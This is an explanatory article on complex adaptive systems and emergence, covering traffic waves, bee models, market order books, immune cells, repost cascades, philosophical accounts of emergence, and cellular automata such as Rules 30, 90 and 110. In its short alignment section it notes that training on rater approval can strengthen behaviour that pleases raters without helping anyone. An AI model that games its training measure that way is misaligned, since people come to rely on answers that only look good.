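# Complex adaptive systems and emergent behaviour: markets, immune systems, social networks and proposals for aligned AI

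## What makes a system complex and adaptive

A complex adaptive system consists of many parts that respond to one another and change their behaviour with experience. The usual examples are markets, immune systems, ecosystems and social networks. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, founded in New Mexico in 1984, began to treat them as a single subject. People who study such systems often hold that nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole from its parts. Some AI researchers now propose building AI as a complex adaptive system, hoping it will do what humans want.

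Road traffic makes the claim about prediction tempting. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) had students drive identical small cars round a circular track, 314 metres in circumference, inside a baseball stadium in Nagoya. The students were told to drive safely in their own manner at a target speed of 30 kilometres an hour. The track had no junctions, slopes or narrow stretches. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars, sometimes jammed with 28 to 30, and jammed with 32 or 34. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars formed and travelled backwards round the circle at about 20 kilometres an hour.

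When a driver gets a little too close to the car ahead and brakes, the driver behind has to brake too. In light traffic, the gaps between cars absorb the disturbance, but in heavy traffic it grows as it passes down the line. On the first of the two days, however, speeds varied no more on a crowded track than on an emptier one, apparently because the drivers were extremely cautious. Tadaki and colleagues kept only the warm-up sessions from that day for the rest of their analysis. The critical number of cars therefore depends partly on how people drive.

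Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the exercise with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring. They told drivers to concentrate on closing any gap that opened, and waves appeared in every experiment. Then they held one car near the average speed of the traffic. The waves died away, fuel use fell by up to 40 per cent, and up to 15 per cent more cars got round in the same time. When the controlled car returned to ordinary human driving, the wave came back, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). The method also worked, at least in part, on a real road. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, reduced the swings in speed on a four-lane highway near Nashville with a single automated vehicle in one lane.

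Someone who knew everything about the cars but nothing about how drivers react to gaps would not have predicted the jam. Knowing both would let them explain it and even remove it. Much of the dispute over unpredictability arises because people make different assumptions about whether the observer knows how the parts interact.

### Agents, feedback and emergence

A complex adaptive system is made up of agents, such as drivers, traders or cells. Each agent follows its own rules for responding to what other agents do. Two agents interact when one's action changes what the other does next. If a chain of these effects leads back to where it started, it forms a feedback loop. Negative feedback weakens the original change, and positive feedback strengthens it.

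*Complex Adaptive Systems* (Miller and Page, 2007) illustrates both with honeybees. Bees huddle and buzz when the hive is too cold, and spread out and fan their wings when it is too hot. The temperature at which a bee reacts depends on its genes. Genetically similar bees all huddle at once, overheat the hive, and then all scatter. In a diverse hive, a few bees react first, the temperature begins to recover, and the rest have less reason to act.

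Their other example is a model of a hive under attack, though they admit that its application to real bees is speculative. Each of a hundred bees joins the defence once the number already fighting reaches her personal threshold. If every threshold is 50.5, no other bee joins unless more than fifty start the fight. If the thresholds instead run from 1 to 100 in steps of one, the average is still 50.5, but a single bee that starts fighting brings in a second, those two bring in a third, and soon the whole hive is fighting. Diversity steadied the hive's temperature, where feedback was negative, but made the defence escalate, where feedback was positive. Studying the average bee would have revealed little about either outcome.

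Emergence is the appearance in a whole of a property or behaviour that none of its parts has alone. Holland (2007), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who invented the genetic algorithm, explains it with chess in *Emergence*. The rules specify how each piece moves, but patterns such as the pin and the gambit depend on how pieces stand in relation to one another, and adding up the rules for individual pieces does not produce them. Philosophers call emergence weak if someone could derive the property by simulating the parts step by step, and strong if no one could derive it even from complete knowledge of the parts and their laws.

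An agent adapts when experience changes its rules. Nothing described so far requires this. The bees in the attack model have fixed thresholds, but they would be adapting if a false alarm on Monday raised their thresholds on Tuesday.

### Two definitions from Santa Fe

The best-known description of complex adaptive systems comes from Holland's 1992 essay. Psych Safety's *Complex Adaptive Systems* summarises it as three shared properties: the systems' parts evolve, their aggregate behaviour differs from the sum of their individual behaviours, and they anticipate. Holland considered anticipation the most important. Agents have internal models of their surroundings and act on the predictions they draw from them, so an expected oil shortage can raise prices even if the shortage never comes.

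By 2006 the list had changed. Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, named four features:

- Parallelism: many agents send and receive signals at the same time.
- Conditional action: an agent's rules have the form "if this signal is present, do that".
- Modularity: groups of rules work as building blocks that an agent can recombine in a new situation.
- Adaptation and evolution: agents change over time, usually in ways that improve their performance.

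The last of these raises two hard problems. One is credit assignment. A chess player who loses a game isn't told which of forty moves lost it. Holland's solution was to run a small market inside each simulated agent. Every rule has a strength, which it uses as currency. Rules whose conditions are met bid for the right to act, and the winners pay their bids to the rules that set up those conditions. Rules that bring in a reward from outside gain strength, and over many rounds the payments pass some of it back to the earlier rules that made the reward possible. The other problem is where new rules come from. Random ones are nearly always useless, so a genetic algorithm crossbreeds strong rules and replaces weak ones with their offspring.

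Holland wrote that the traditional method of studying the parts and adding up their behaviour "does not work", and that one must study the interactions as well as the parts. This advice about what to measure is milder than the slogan usually drawn from it, and leaves open whether someone who had measured the interactions could predict the whole.

It is also debatable how much complex adaptive systems have in common. Smith and Bedau (2000) describe another list, from Holland's 1995 book, of four properties and three mechanisms. Holland (1993) made only a modest claim for the common label, calling it a sign of "our intuition that there are general principles". Researchers still dispute how far Holland's principles govern real adaptive systems, according to *Adaptive Computation*, a largely admiring survey of Holland's work. Holland also proposed a regularity of practical importance, that every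 carefully studied complex adaptive system has lever points, where a simple intervention has a lasting and directed effect, as a vaccine does in the immune system. But there is no theory of where to look for them.

Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics and a co-founder of the institute, based his account of complex adaptive systems on learning. *Plectics* (Gell-Mann, 1996) describes a system that takes in a stream of data and compresses the regularities it finds into a schema, a compact model that it uses to describe or predict the world, or to decide what to do. The results then favour some schemata over their rivals. In biological evolution the schema is the genotype, and in science it is a theory.

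The two accounts are similar but differ on what counts as the system. In a 1997 recording, Web of Stories' *Complex adaptive systems*, Gell-Mann remarked that what he called complex adaptive systems were what Holland called adaptive agents. For Holland, a trader is part of the system, which is the market, whereas for Gell-Mann the trader is itself a complex adaptive system and the market may be one too. Gell-Mann gave a neural network on a computer as another example in a separate recording, Web of Stories' *Competition among different schemata*. A single AI model in training is therefore a complex adaptive system by Gell-Mann's definition but not by Holland's, which requires a population of interacting components.

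Gell-Mann began his chapter *Complex Adaptive Systems* (1994) by observing that the groups at Santa Fe had different points of view and different vocabularies. The economist Brian Arthur, also at Santa Fe, used a broader definition. In *Complexity and the Economy* (1999), he counted any system whose elements adapt or react to the pattern they create, and included the ions in a magnetic material.

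Adaptation can fail to benefit the whole system, or even the agent that adapts. *Murray Gell-Mann* (Boda, 2020) quotes several of Gell-Mann's reasons why adaptation goes wrong. A system can mistake chance for regularity, which is how Gell-Mann explained much superstition. It can settle on a schema that is better than similar ones and miss a far better one. It can also adapt too slowly, so that its traits suit past conditions. David Sloan Wilson's *Two Meanings of Complex Adaptive Systems* (2016) adds a distinction that matters for anyone who wants to copy these systems. An immune system or an ant colony is adaptive as a whole because natural selection acted on whole organisms and whole colonies. An ecosystem only contains adaptive agents, and selection among them tends to undermine the organisation of the whole. Wilson applies the same rule to human societies.

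### Complicated, complex and adaptive

An airliner has far more parts than the Nagoya track had cars, yet engineers can predict how it will fly. Most writers on the subject distinguish complicated systems, such as an airliner, from complex ones, such as an economy, but they do not all put the boundary in the same place.

Miller and Page propose testing for complexity by removing a part. A car without one of its seats is slightly simpler, while a car without its timing belt is useless, and they take the second kind of dependence as the mark of complexity. In *Engineering complex systems*, Ottino used an elaborate mechanical watch with roughly a thousand parts as his example of a merely complicated system, and noted that one key defect may stop it. Miller and Page's test would class that watch as complex. It would also wrongly exclude markets, which, as Miller and Page themselves point out,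 go on setting sensible prices while traders come and go.

Ottino's other criterion, that complicated systems do not adapt, works better. When a supplier fails, rival firms raise their output and customers look for substitutes without anyone planning it, whereas a part of an airliner takes over another's work only if an engineer arranged for it. Amaral and Lee (2006), in *Engineering Complex Systems*, similarly contrast a flight to Mars, which engineers can split into separate problems, with a self-supporting colony there, which needs a working ecosystem. The nearest trial on Earth was Biosphere 2, a sealed dome that cost $150 million. Eight people tried to live in it from 1991 to 1993, but harvests were poor and oxygen fell by 25 per cent.

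Complex systems need not be adaptive. Holland counted a hurricane as emergent, and Gell-Mann put galaxies among the complex but nonadaptive systems. Publishing a forecast does not change a storm's path, but people in a market or a crowd can react to a forecast of their behaviour and so change the outcome. If enough traders believe a forecast that a price will rise, their buying helps to raise it. Other forecasts are self-defeating. Arthur imagined a hundred people who each want to visit a bar only if fewer than sixty others will be there. If all of them believe a forecast of a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded.

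### How a market, a lymphocyte and a follower network work

Most stock exchanges keep an order book. A buy order usually names the highest price the buyer will pay, and a sell order the lowest price the seller will accept. When a new order's price is compatible with that of a waiting order, the exchange matches the two at the waiting order's price. Otherwise the new order joins the book. Suppose sellers are offering 100 shares at $10.01, another 100 at $10.02 and 300 at $10.05. Someone who wants 250 shares at once takes all of the first two lots and 50 shares of the third, and the latest price becomes $10.05. If the sellers at $10.02 had just withdrawn, the same order would have bought 150 shares at $10.05 instead of 50. The price therefore depends on who is waiting as well as on who is buying, and both groups watch the price.

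Lymphocytes are the white blood cells that recognise particular targets. Each one randomly shuffles segments of its genes as it develops, and so makes many copies of a single kind of receptor. A T cell's receptor recognises fragments of protein, called peptides, that other cells display on their surface. A B cell's receptor binds molecules directly, and the cell's descendants can release it into the blood as antibody. When a receptor binds its target and other immune cells supply confirming signals, the lymphocyte divides and its daughter cells inherit the receptor. Ten rounds of division turn one cell into about a thousand. Most of these cells die once the infection is over, but some survive as memory cells, which make the next response faster. Because the shuffling is random, some receptors bind the body's own tissues, and the body has to remove or restrain the cells that carry them.

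On a social network where following is one-way, a post goes to the author's followers, and any of them who repost it pass it on to their own. Suppose every post or repost reaches 200 new people. If one in a hundred of them reposts, each repost leads on average to two more, and the number of reposts doubles at every step. If only one in four hundred does, each repost leads on average to half a repost, and the spread soon stops. Even at the higher rate, about one post in five will die out by chance if people decide independently. In real networks, followers overlap, the platform's ranking software chooses what people see, and a visible count of reposts can make the next person more likely to repost, which is the same kind of positive feedback as in the hive under attack.

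### What alignment means

An AI system is aligned to the extent that its behaviour agrees with what humans intend or value. Intentions and values can conflict, since a system may do exactly what its user intends while harming people whose interests the user ignores. People also disagree with one another about values.

Developers train an AI model by adjusting it to score well on some measure. Gell-Mann noted that a machine built to win at chess has a well-defined measure of success because its designer supplies one from outside. Nobody has an equally exact measure of what humans value, so developers use a substitute, such as the approval of people who rate the model's answers. Training then strengthens whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that pleases the raters but helps nobody else.

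An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over several steps, alone or with others. When many agents trade, negotiate or share work, the group's alignment may differ from that of its members. Similarly, the drivers in the Nagoya stadium had all agreed to drive safely at about 30 kilometres an hour, but traffic still jammed when there were enough cars on the track.

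## Philosophical accounts of being unpredictable from the parts

The claim that nobody can predict a system from its parts has at least four meanings, and each has a different remedy.

| Meaning of "unpredictable" | What stands in the way | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underivable in principle | No law learned from simpler systems covers this one | Only observing the system itself |
| Derivable only by simulation | No method is quicker than working through every step | A computer that runs faster than the system |
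| Limited by measurement error | Small errors about the starting state keep growing | More exact measurement, for a while |
| Unpredicted because a fact was unknown | Someone lacks a fact or law about the parts and how they interact | Finding it out |

People easily confuse these kinds of unpredictability. Surprise at the Nagoya jam, for instance, is no evidence that it was impossible in principle to derive, since someone might have learned the missing fact about drivers by watching a busy road for an afternoon.

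The limit set by measurement error comes from the study of chaos, in which small differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly doubles it, dropping any whole number in front of the decimal point each time. The result after n steps is whatever follows the decimal point in 2ⁿ times the starting number, so it can be calculated without simulating the steps in between. But an error of one in a million in the starting number also doubles at every step. After twenty steps the error is as large as the whole range of possible answers, so prediction fails.

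### Broad's archangel

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic account of underivability in principle. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), he called a whole emergent if nobody could deduce its behaviour, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of how its parts are arranged and how they behave alone or in other combinations. He did not think anything supernatural joined the parts. He thought the same parts in the same arrangement would always behave in the same way, but people would have to observe the whole to learn how it behaves.

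Broad gives the example of two taps. Even if you know how much water each delivers alone, you cannot assume that together they will deliver the sum, because taps that share a pipe may each run more slowly. To predict any whole, you need a law for combining the parts as well as knowledge of the parts, and people learn such laws by observing combinations. Strictly, then, even a clock's behaviour cannot be predicted from knowledge of its parts alone. But the laws for combining springs and wheels carry over from other machines, so someone who had never seen a clock could work out from a description how it would run.

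As far as anyone knew in 1925, no study of silver, chlorine or their other compounds would reveal the properties of silver chloride, so a chemist had to examine a sample. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could see atoms and had unlimited powers of calculation. If chemical compounds are emergent, even the archangel would need to examine a sample. Broad did not claim to know that compounds are emergent, and he offered living bodies as another possible case.

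### Emergence relative to a theory

In 1948 the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim argued that asking whether a property is emergent makes no sense until someone specifies what counts as a part, which facts about the parts are available, and which theory is used to make predictions. The volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules. The voltage of a set of batteries depends on how they are connected, so it can't be predicted from a list of their separate voltages. But if "all the properties" of hydrogen include forming water with oxygen, nothing about water is emergent. The current in a wire that joins copper and zinc in sulphuric acid can be predicted only with a theory that includes the laws of batteries.

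For Hempel and Oppenheim, a property is emergent relative to a theory, a division into parts and a list of facts about those parts if nobody can deduce it from these. It may stop being emergent when the theory improves. Broad had written that it would be useless to compare compounds with their elements in search of a general law. Against this, Hempel and Oppenheim cited Mendeleev, who in 1871 used regularities among the known elements to predict a new one and several of its compounds. Chemists discovered the element, germanium, in 1886. In 1927, two years after Broad's book, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond.

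Even a long failure to predict something is therefore poor evidence that it is underivable in principle. Some things may still be underivable, since Broad's definition concerned complete knowledge, which nobody had in 1925 or 1948. But anyone who says that a market is underivable in principle would need a reason to think that no future theory of traders and their interactions will let us derive its behaviour, and it is hard to see what that reason could be.

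### Consciousness and Kim's argument

Broad thought that even if chemistry turned out to be deducible from the parts, the archangel could not deduce properties like smell. It could deduce that ammonia contains three hydrogen atoms to one of nitrogen, dissolves readily in water, and causes certain changes in the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerve. But it could not know that ammonia would smell as it does, or smell at all, without having smelled it or heard about it from someone who had.

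Later philosophers, such as David Chalmers, have similarly argued that complete physical knowledge of a brain would leave out what its owner's experiences feel like. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, mentions these felt qualities as perhaps the one exception to the rule that emergence is relative to our theories and abilities. Hempel and Oppenheim would have made no exception, because to them calling the mind emergent meant only that the theories of the day did not explain it. The argument about experience does claim more than that current science lacks an explanation, since it is hard to imagine what further fact about nerves would tell the archangel about the smell, but this difficulty does not show that no explanation exists.

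The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a different problem, about whether a strongly emergent property could cause anything. Suppose a pain is strongly emergent and makes someone pull a hand away from a stove. The pain depends on a brain state. The hand's movement is a physical event, and if every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, the brain state and nerve signals already account for it. So either the pain does nothing, or every such movement has two complete causes, or the pain is nothing over and above the brain state and is therefore not strongly emergent. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2003), sums this up as a competition for influence that the lower level always wins.

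A defender of strong emergence can deny that physical causes are always sufficient. The particles in a brain would then sometimes move in ways that the laws governing simpler matter do not predict. Bedau accepts that this is possible and says good enough evidence should persuade us of it. But he found that nearly every attempt to provide scientific evidence went back to a single account of consciousness that the neuroscientist Roger Sperry had published more than thirty years earlier.

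Kim's argument is compatible with the ordinary claim that a traffic jam delays a driver. The jam delays her because the car in front has stopped, and it has no separate causal power to compete with that. The case that consciousness is underivable from the parts does not support the view that markets are underivable in principle. Broad's archangel could predict everything that ammonia does to the nose and nerves, but not how it smells. The archangel would fail to predict traders' behaviour only if their experiences also moved matter in ways that physics does not cover, and Kim's argument makes that hard to believe.

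### The Game of Life

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, called strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and proposed a milder kind. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules that govern the parts and from the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rules repeatedly to every part. The external conditions are the starting state, any outside inputs, and any chance events along the way.

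Bedau illustrated this with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are and otherwise dies. All cells change at the same time.

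The glider is a pattern of five living cells, shown here in black:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | □■□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ | □□□□ |
| Row 2 | □□■□ | ■□■□ | □□■□ | □■□□ | □□■□ |
| Row 3 | ■■■□ | □■■□ | ■□■□ | □□■■ | □□□■ |
| Row 4 | □□□□ | □■□□ | □■■□ | □■■□ | □■■■ |

At the first step, the top cell and the cell at the left end of row 3 die because each has only one living neighbour. Two dead cells, one at the left end of row 2 and one below the middle of row 3, come alive because each has exactly three living neighbours. The other three living cells survive. Two cells also die and two come alive at each of the next three steps. After the fourth step, the original shape reappears one square lower and one square to the right. The glider moves even though every cell stays in place and the rule contains nothing about motion.

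A glider alone on the grid is not a good example of weak emergence, however. Anyone who has worked through a single cycle knows that after four million steps it will be a million squares down and a million to the right. Bedau's main example is a different five-cell pattern, the R pentomino. After 100 steps it has produced a glider and five stable square blocks, among other debris. By step 150 there are two gliders and only three blocks. Bedau wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to let the game run. It settles down after 1,103 steps. From then on, gliders travel away across the empty grid and everything else stays still or flips between two shapes, so the number of living cells no longer changes.

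The rule and the starting pattern determine everything that follows, so everything here can be derived in principle. A cell is either alive or dead, so there is no measurement error. An observer with unlimited powers of calculation would reach step 1,103 sooner than a person would but, in Bedau's view, would have to go through the same steps.

### Objections to weak emergence

Bedau's definition needs a clear line between simulating something and working it out another way. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites the philosopher Alan Baker (2010), who reads simulating as applying the update rule one time step after another. On that reading, the R pentomino is an awkward example. Running the Game of Life for 1,103 steps shows the grid at step 1,103, but concluding that the pattern will never grow again requires recognising the gliders and stable shapes and reasoning that they will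 carry on in the same way. Simulation cannot replace this ordinary mathematical reasoning, because it can only cover a finite number of steps.

Bedau could answer that nobody would have known which shapes to reason about without running the game. That seems right, but it changes the definition of weak emergence to cover anything whose derivation needs some simulation, which suggests that weak emergence comes in degrees.

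Whether a pattern is predictable from the parts also depends on what counts as a part. Traders are the parts in a model of a market, and neurons are the parts in a model of one trader's decision. A price pattern might follow from a simple formula about traders but require an enormous simulation to derive from neurons. Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement to specify the parts therefore applies to Bedau's account as well.

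The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that weak emergence is a fact about what we can work out and not about the world. Bedau replies that what matters is whether a shorter derivation exists, even if nobody has found it, a position he defended again in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008). In support, Berenstain cites Cantor's proof that the whole numbers cannot be paired off with the real numbers, which mathematicians do not attribute to a lack of human cleverness. Huneman points to a theorem about networks of simple automata, in which the rules determine whether there is a fast way to calculate a later state, regardless of who is predicting it. Some rules allow a fast method, and others allow none unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

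These replies show that whether a shortcut exists is an objective matter, but it is much harder to know whether one exists in a particular case. Someone may still find a quick way to predict the fate of a pattern that everyone now simulates, which would mean that the obstacle was only that nobody knew the shortcut. The replies also don't answer part of Wilson's objection, because a pattern can be objectively hard to calculate and still have no causal powers beyond those of its parts. Bedau accepts this and thinks it is why weak emergence is respectable.

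Berenstain objects that the definition is too broad. A Life grid can pass from one random scatter of cells to another, and if only simulation reveals the later scatter, it counts as weakly emergent despite having no pattern. Berenstain therefore adds the condition that the state must be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a cell-by-cell list. A grid of 144 cells with 28 black ones qualifies, because a description can list the black cells and say that the rest are white. Berenstain overstates the saving by putting this description at 29 bits, against 144 for the full list. Naming one cell out of 144 takes more than seven bits, and even the best code for grids with 28 black cells needs about 100.

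A bigger difficulty with the new condition is that it mainly excludes disorder that was present at the start. Berenstain measures compressibility by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pattern. A short program can usually produce a large pattern that grew from a simple start, because it needs only the starting cells, the rule of Life and the number of steps. The R pentomino's debris at step 500 is therefore compressible by this measure, however disorderly it looks. Huneman instead applies the word "emergent" primarily to processes. The interesting ones are then those in which researchers can pick out recurring regions and particle-like shapes, and describe what happens as collisions between them.

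### Whether the word explains anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the discussion site LessWrong, objected to using "emergence" as an explanation. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), he accepted statements such as "Chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms" if a specific model of those interactions follows, because the model can then be judged on its merits. He argued that the usual definition of emergence, taken literally, fits everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent gives almost no information about it. Someone who learns that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon can make no new predictions. Yudkowsky suggested deleting the word from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether anything had been lost.

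Calling a property emergent sometimes conveys some information. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a LessWrong post, argues that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" conveys more than "consciousness is a phenomenon". That is true, since it implies that the parts are not conscious. The same point came up when a reader offered Yudkowsky superconductivity as a perfect example of emergence. He replied that the lack of superconductivity was emergent too. Another reader disagreed, because the parts of an ordinary lump of metal do not superconduct either. But the term conveys only a little. Bedau calls a property nominally emergent if it is of a kind that the parts cannot have, and notes that even being a circle qualifies, since a single point has no shape.

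*Emergence Spirals* (2025), a longer reply on LessWrong, proposes a stricter definition, under which a system is emergent when it is more complex than the sum of its parts and matches some large-scale pattern or function more closely than it matches its components. The main example is eyes, which have evolved independently many times from different cells but share a function. The feeding network of a slime mould can likewise resemble the Tokyo railway system, because both connect scattered points efficiently. The post adds that emergence proceeds in cycles. Some friction disturbs a stable system, which settles into a new balance that becomes the foundation for something else, as a road network does for trade.

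The examples show that someone can predict features of a whole while knowing little about its parts. An engineer who knows where the food is, and that a slime mould does better with short tubes, could sketch a plausible network without studying slime moulds. But the prediction comes from the pressure for efficiency, and the engineer could make it without using the word "emergent". The criteria are also loose. When readers asked what "complex" meant, the answer was "intricately ordered", which is not much easier to measure. The Nagoya traffic jam, a standard case of emergence, would also be hard to count as emergent under these criteria, since it serves no function.

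One commenter complained that giving "emergence" a new meaning does not answer a criticism of how people had used the word. Another thought that Yudkowsky had criticized careless writers and ignored the serious philosophers. Both have a point. Yudkowsky's objection is a good one against people who offer the word as an explanation, but Broad, Hempel and Oppenheim, and Bedau did not do that, and they all said exactly what they meant by it.

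People who call a pattern emergent also need to say which parts they have in mind, what rules the parts follow, how the rules produce the pattern, and what would happen if something changed. "The jam was an emergent phenomenon" leaves all of this out. A fuller explanation is that braking grows as it passes down a crowded line of cars, which implies that one steadily driven car should calm the traffic, as Stern and colleagues found. Anyone who also calls a pattern unpredictable has to say what prevents prediction. If an economist says only that a market crash was emergent and that nobody could have predicted it, a regulator still does not know whether to pay for better data, a faster computer or more research on traders.

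## Mathematical results on predicting a whole from its parts

Weak emergence, in Bedau's sense, requires systems whose later states can be derived only by simulation. Much of the mathematical work on whether such systems exist uses one-dimensional cellular automata, which are simpler than the Game of Life. Each consists of a row of black or white cells and a rule that sets a cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules, numbered 0 to 255.

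Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Rule 30 is slightly more involved. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from a single black cell, the two rules produce these rows:

| | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
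| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | □□□□■□□□□ | □□□□■□□□□ |
| Row 1 | □□□■□■□□□ | □□□■■■□□□ |
| Row 2 | □□■□□□■□□ | □□■■□□■□□ |
| Row 3 | □■□■□■□■□ | □■■□■■■■□ |
| Row 4 | ■□□□□□□□■ | ■■□□■□□□■ |

When Rule 90 starts from a single black cell, any row can be worked out without simulating the rows before it. In Pascal's triangle, every number is the sum of the two above it, and a sum is odd exactly when one of the two numbers is odd and the other even. Similarly, a cell in Rule 90 is black exactly when one of its two neighbours in the row above is black and the other white. The black cells in row t therefore match the odd numbers in row t of the triangle (Pascal's triangle modulo 2). Counting from zero, the kth number in row t is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t. In binary, 1,024 is a 1 followed by ten zeros, so only k = 0 and k = 1,024 qualify,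 and row 1,024 has exactly two black cells, each 1,024 places from the centre. The row before it has 1,024 black cells, because 1,023 in binary is ten 1s and every k from 0 to 1,023 qualifies.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30. Its centre column begins black, black, white, black, black, and continues to look like a series of coin tosses. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for answers to three questions about the column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n. Even a "yes" to the last question would leave room for a large shortcut. Finding the millionth cell by simulation means computing hundreds of billions of cells, so a proof that it takes at least a million operations would not rule out a method thousands of times faster.

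### Rule 110 and undecidable questions

Under Rule 110, a cell becomes black unless the cell and its two neighbours are all black or all white, or only the left neighbour is black. Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that this rule can carry out any computation a computer can, given a starting row that encodes the program.

Rule 110 is therefore subject to a limit that Alan Turing found in the 1930s. No program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. The second program then runs for ever if the checker's result is yes, and stops if it is no. When given its own text, the second program does the opposite of what the checker predicts,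 so the checker cannot exist.

A starting row for Rule 110 can encode a program so that a certain sequence of cells appears only if the program stops. Therefore, no method can tell, for every starting row, whether that sequence will ever appear, which makes the question undecidable. *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026) uses the term "strong emergence" for such undecidable questions, although it also states that the rule and the starting row still fix the answer. This is confusing because these cases are not strongly emergent in the philosophers' sense.

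Undecidability also requires an unlimited number of cells. A ring of 300 two-state cells has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat from there. Simulating it up to that point would answer every question about its future. The simulation may take too much time and money to be practical, because 2³⁰⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, but the questions are still decidable.

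### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who numbered the 256 rules, used the term "computational irreducibility" for the lack of any shortcut to predicting a system's behaviour. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he wrote that predicting an irreducible system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". He thought such systems were everywhere in nature and that this was why science had made so little progress with complex systems.

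The philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, explains shortcuts with bacteria that divide once in every generation. Starting with one bacterium and adding each new one separately takes 1,048,575 additions over twenty generations. Doubling the total each generation takes twenty steps, and calculating 2²⁰ by repeated squaring takes fewer still. The first method is reducible because the others get the same answer with less work. An irreducible process has no quicker method.

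Irreducible rules are hard to recognise by looking, because a random-looking pattern is poor evidence of irreducibility. Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes: those that settle into a uniform state, those that settle into simple repeating structures, those that look random, and those that mix order with randomness. He suggested that most rules in the last two classes are irreducible. Rule 90 looks random if it starts from a random row, so Tabatabaei Ghomi puts it in the third class. But it has a shortcut from any starting row. For example, after 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start.

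Irreducibility also prevents a prediction from skipping steps, but it does not limit how fast a computer can run them. If a computer can simulate a month of trading in an hour, the lack of a formula does not prevent forecasting the month.

### Predicting a coarser description

In 2004, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* whether an irreducible automaton might become predictable under coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few summary quantities. They divided the row of cells into blocks of N, gave each block a single label, and looked for a new rule for updating the labels. For every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then labelling the blocks had to give the same result as labelling the blocks first and running the new rule for one step.

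The best example is Rule 146, a cellular automaton whose patterns look random. If its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, then three steps of Rule 146 match one step of Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A solid stretch of black blocks therefore loses one block from each end every three steps. A stretch of nine blocks shrinks to seven, five, three and one, and disappears after fifteen steps. This can be predicted without simulating Rule 146, but the prediction leaves out all the fine detail that makes the pattern look random.

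Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some from every class. Rule 30 was among the 16 they could not coarse-grain. They did not know whether these failures were due to a lack of computing power or some deeper reason.

Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that they counted as proven to be irreducible, and the simple description they found for it predicts only the absence of one five-cell sequence. The sequence white, black, white, black, white can occur in the starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it. If that block is labelled black and every other block white, the coarse picture is blank from the first step onwards. The prediction is correct but, as they admitted, trivial. Later writers made it sound more impressive. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes Rule 110 as becoming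 "a much simpler predictable system", and *Prediction* (2010) makes a similar claim.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's more general point still holds. A proof that a system is irreducible leaves open whether a particular question about it has a quick answer. They described an automaton in which every cell carries a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but the digits alone are easy to predict.

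No general method exists for finding the easy questions. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* proves that most possible histories of a system have no short description, and that no algorithm can always find the shortest description when a short one exists. However, a scientist rarely needs the shortest description, because a reasonably short one that gives good predictions is enough.

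### Does irreducibility make anything unpredictable?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. Wolfram never defined a step of computation precisely or proved his general claim, so Tabatabaei Ghomi tries several precise definitions of irreducibility. If it means undecidability, it rules out a single method that works for every case, but not separate methods that each work for many cases. If it means that no rival method needs fewer steps as the task grows, this holds only in the long run, and a rival may still be faster over the period that matters. If it means that the exact answer takes too much computation to find, an approximate answer may still take little.

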